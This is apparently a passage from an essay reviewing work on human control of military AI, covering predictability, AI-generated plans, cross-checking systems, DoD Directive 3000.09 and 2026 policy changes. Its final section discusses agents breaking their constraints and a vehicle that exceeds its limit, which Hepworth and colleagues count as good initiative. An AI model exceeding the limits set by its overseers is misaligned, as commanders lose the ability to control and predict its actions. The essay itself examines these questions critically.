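Wood accepts that AI will sometimes surprise its handlers. He builds this into his definition of intelligence, taken from Wang, as the capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". He addresses the concern about unpredictability with Arthur Holland Michel's example of a drone mapping a network of tunnels. Nobody can say in advance what the drone will do, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels, but the same is true of a soldier sent into them. In Wood's view, the handler needs to know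 only how the drone would respond to conditions such as a fork in the tunnel or a flood.

This is a good answer for forks and floods, but a weaker one for conditions that nobody thought to list. A dog handler has some idea of what might upset a dog, such as gunfire or another dog, and can watch for it. Machines can fail over things that wouldn't trouble a person or a dog, as ALVINN did on roads without grass at the side. A handler who had driven ALVINN only on grassy roads would have felt that she knew it well, and would have expected trouble only if somebody had found out what it was steering by and told her. Wood assigns explanations to the engineers and prediction to the soldiers, but some of the soldiers' best predictions will come from engineers' explanations.

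He also sets aside systems that go on learning once they are in use, whose old test results may no longer apply.

### Advice that is useful because it is surprising

So far the person has given the orders and the machine has carried them out. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) instead considers a commander who receives plans from an AI. It argues that the more creative the plan, the less she will be able to understand it at the time. Its example is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a mistake, but it proved pivotal.

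Predictability is a poor standard for a program that recommends plans. If a captain could have predicted the plan, the program has done little more than save her time. Hill and Blair don't think explanation will help either, because they expect a program to give a plausible account that may have little to do with its calculations. They also cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a crisis over Taiwan, in which leaders slowed down to question the AI's logic.

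The proposed remedy comes from artillery, where crews fire only when independently calculated firing solutions match. Several separately built AI systems would work on the same problem, and a plan would reach the commander only if they agreed on it. If they disagreed, a person would step in.

Systems built by separate developers can still make the same errors if they share data. If each of three systems gives a bad plan one time in ten, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together only once in a thousand cases. But if all three rely on the same false report of the enemy's position in one case in twenty, they will be wrong together at least that often, and may well agree with one another. Agreement also doesn't show that the systems have interpreted the commander's purpose correctly, since all three can solve the wrong problem.

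Cross-checking also works worst for the plans that Hill and Blair most want to keep. If only one of the three systems is strong enough to find a brilliant plan, the other two will disagree with it. The decision then passes to a person who, by Hill and Blair's own argument, can't understand the plan well enough to judge it.

Their historical example doesn't quite fit their claim. In 1863 Grant proposed to march round Vicksburg without a secure supply line. Sherman understood the plan and predicted disaster, but he did his part because he knew and trusted Grant, and the plan worked. This supports building up a record with an adviser before you need to follow its strangest advice, but it doesn't show that commanders can do without understanding the plan. Officers may also be slow to trust machines in that way. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study by Lushenko and Sparrow in which US military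 cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where people directed robots than in teams where the machine gave direction.

Pfaff's *From Reliability to Fit* (2026) explains why a track record is harder to interpret for plans than for most other outputs. If a program labels a vehicle as an enemy tank, somebody can in principle check the label, and engineers can retrain the program if it was wrong. Plans have no right answer to check against, since a failed plan may have been the best available and a successful one may have been lucky. Pfaff borrows John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which don't. Locating an enemy battalion is a puzzle, but working out what its commander intends is closer to a mystery.

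Pfaff cites Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. This is a problem for Wood's argument, because a handler who has predicted her machine correctly for six months has good reason to trust it and may not be watching when it does something unexpected.

Pfaff would judge the whole headquarters, people and machines together, by how well it fits its surroundings. He asks whether it picks out the information that matters without overloading anyone, produces plausible explanations that people can act on, and changes its picture of the situation when events contradict it. Suppose a program expects the enemy to defend a bridge, and the enemy leaves. The staff adapts its plan if it sends troops across, but it adapts its picture only if it also asks why the program misjudged the enemy. Pfaff thinks armies neglect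 this second kind of adaptation.

Pfaff compares this with predators, which don't need to catch everything they chase. The comparison is reasonable for decisions an army makes every day, but a commander who decides only once whether to attack a town can't average the result over many decisions. Pfaff also gives no threshold at which the fit becomes too poor to continue. And although he treats understanding as shared across the headquarters, one officer remains responsible. If the staff can understand the plan only by working together with the software, she has to answer for a plan she couldn't have defended herself.

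### What the rules require

Official policy tends to favour human judgement without specifying how much. The main US text is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, which the department issued in November 2012 and last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the directive's central principle is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a summary still awaiting peer review, adds that people must be able to intervene if a weapon starts to operate in unintended ways.

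A person can't exercise much judgement about a weapon she doesn't understand, so the directive implies some understanding on the human side. Wood notes that the department and the International Committee of the Red Cross both name explainability as a relevant factor. None of these requirements covers whether the machine has understood the commander. The directive concerns weapons, so it probably doesn't cover an unarmed vehicle evacuating a casualty.

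The requirements described here may change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending and criticised the lack of a settled meaning for "autonomous weapons".

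Congress may also write some of them into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 repeats the phrase about appropriate judgement and would require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Legislative text from the U.S. Senate (2026) would make it policy to use autonomy as much as practicable, with "continuous and rigorous human oversight". If "continuous" means that somebody watches the machine throughout its mission, the policy would rule out delegation during radio silence, but if it means oversight at every stage from design to review, meaningful human command could satisfy it.

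US military doctrine has moved towards less direct human control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026. The revised doctrine describes a possible shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This is compatible with the doctrine because the official was describing present practice, not the possible future the doctrine covers.

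Hepworth and colleagues report that the United Nations' group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They present this as part of the shift that leads to their own proposal. It supports the proposal only in part, because the new wording lets the amount of control vary with the situation, as they would want, but keeps the word "control".

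### Whether agents stay within their limits

Bounded delegation works only if the machine stays within its bounds, and a machine that has the correct goal may still break them. In *AM-Bench*, clarification helped agents much more with unclear goals than with keeping to constraints.

Those were language-model agents. Builders of a military ground vehicle can enforce some limits outside the AI, for example with a separate circuit that cuts the engine at a boundary line. But armies also want agents that run entirely in software. NDTV reports that the Pentagon has announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting. Cutting an engine would not stop one of these agents from recommending a target outside its assigned area.

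Hepworth and colleagues say that meaningful human command requires machines to be more autonomous, and they expect greater autonomy to make behaviour less deterministic. The same order could then lead to different actions on different days, so one trial in which a machine kept to its limits would be weak evidence that it would do so again.

The vehicle in the evacuation story went beyond its limit, and Hepworth and colleagues treat that as good mission command. An observer couldn't tell disciplined initiative from disobedience just by seeing that a machine had exceeded its limit. She would also need to know what the commander wanted and whether the machine had acted on it.

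An army that wants only predictable behaviour can avoid the problem by forbidding both. Its vehicle would wait beside the fallen tree until somebody answered the radio, and the casualty might die. If the army wants the vehicle to take the detour, the vehicle must be able to work from the purpose of an order, and its commander needs good evidence that it does. Even then, the commander should specify which limits the vehicle may exceed if it reports doing so, and have separate hardware enforce the rest.
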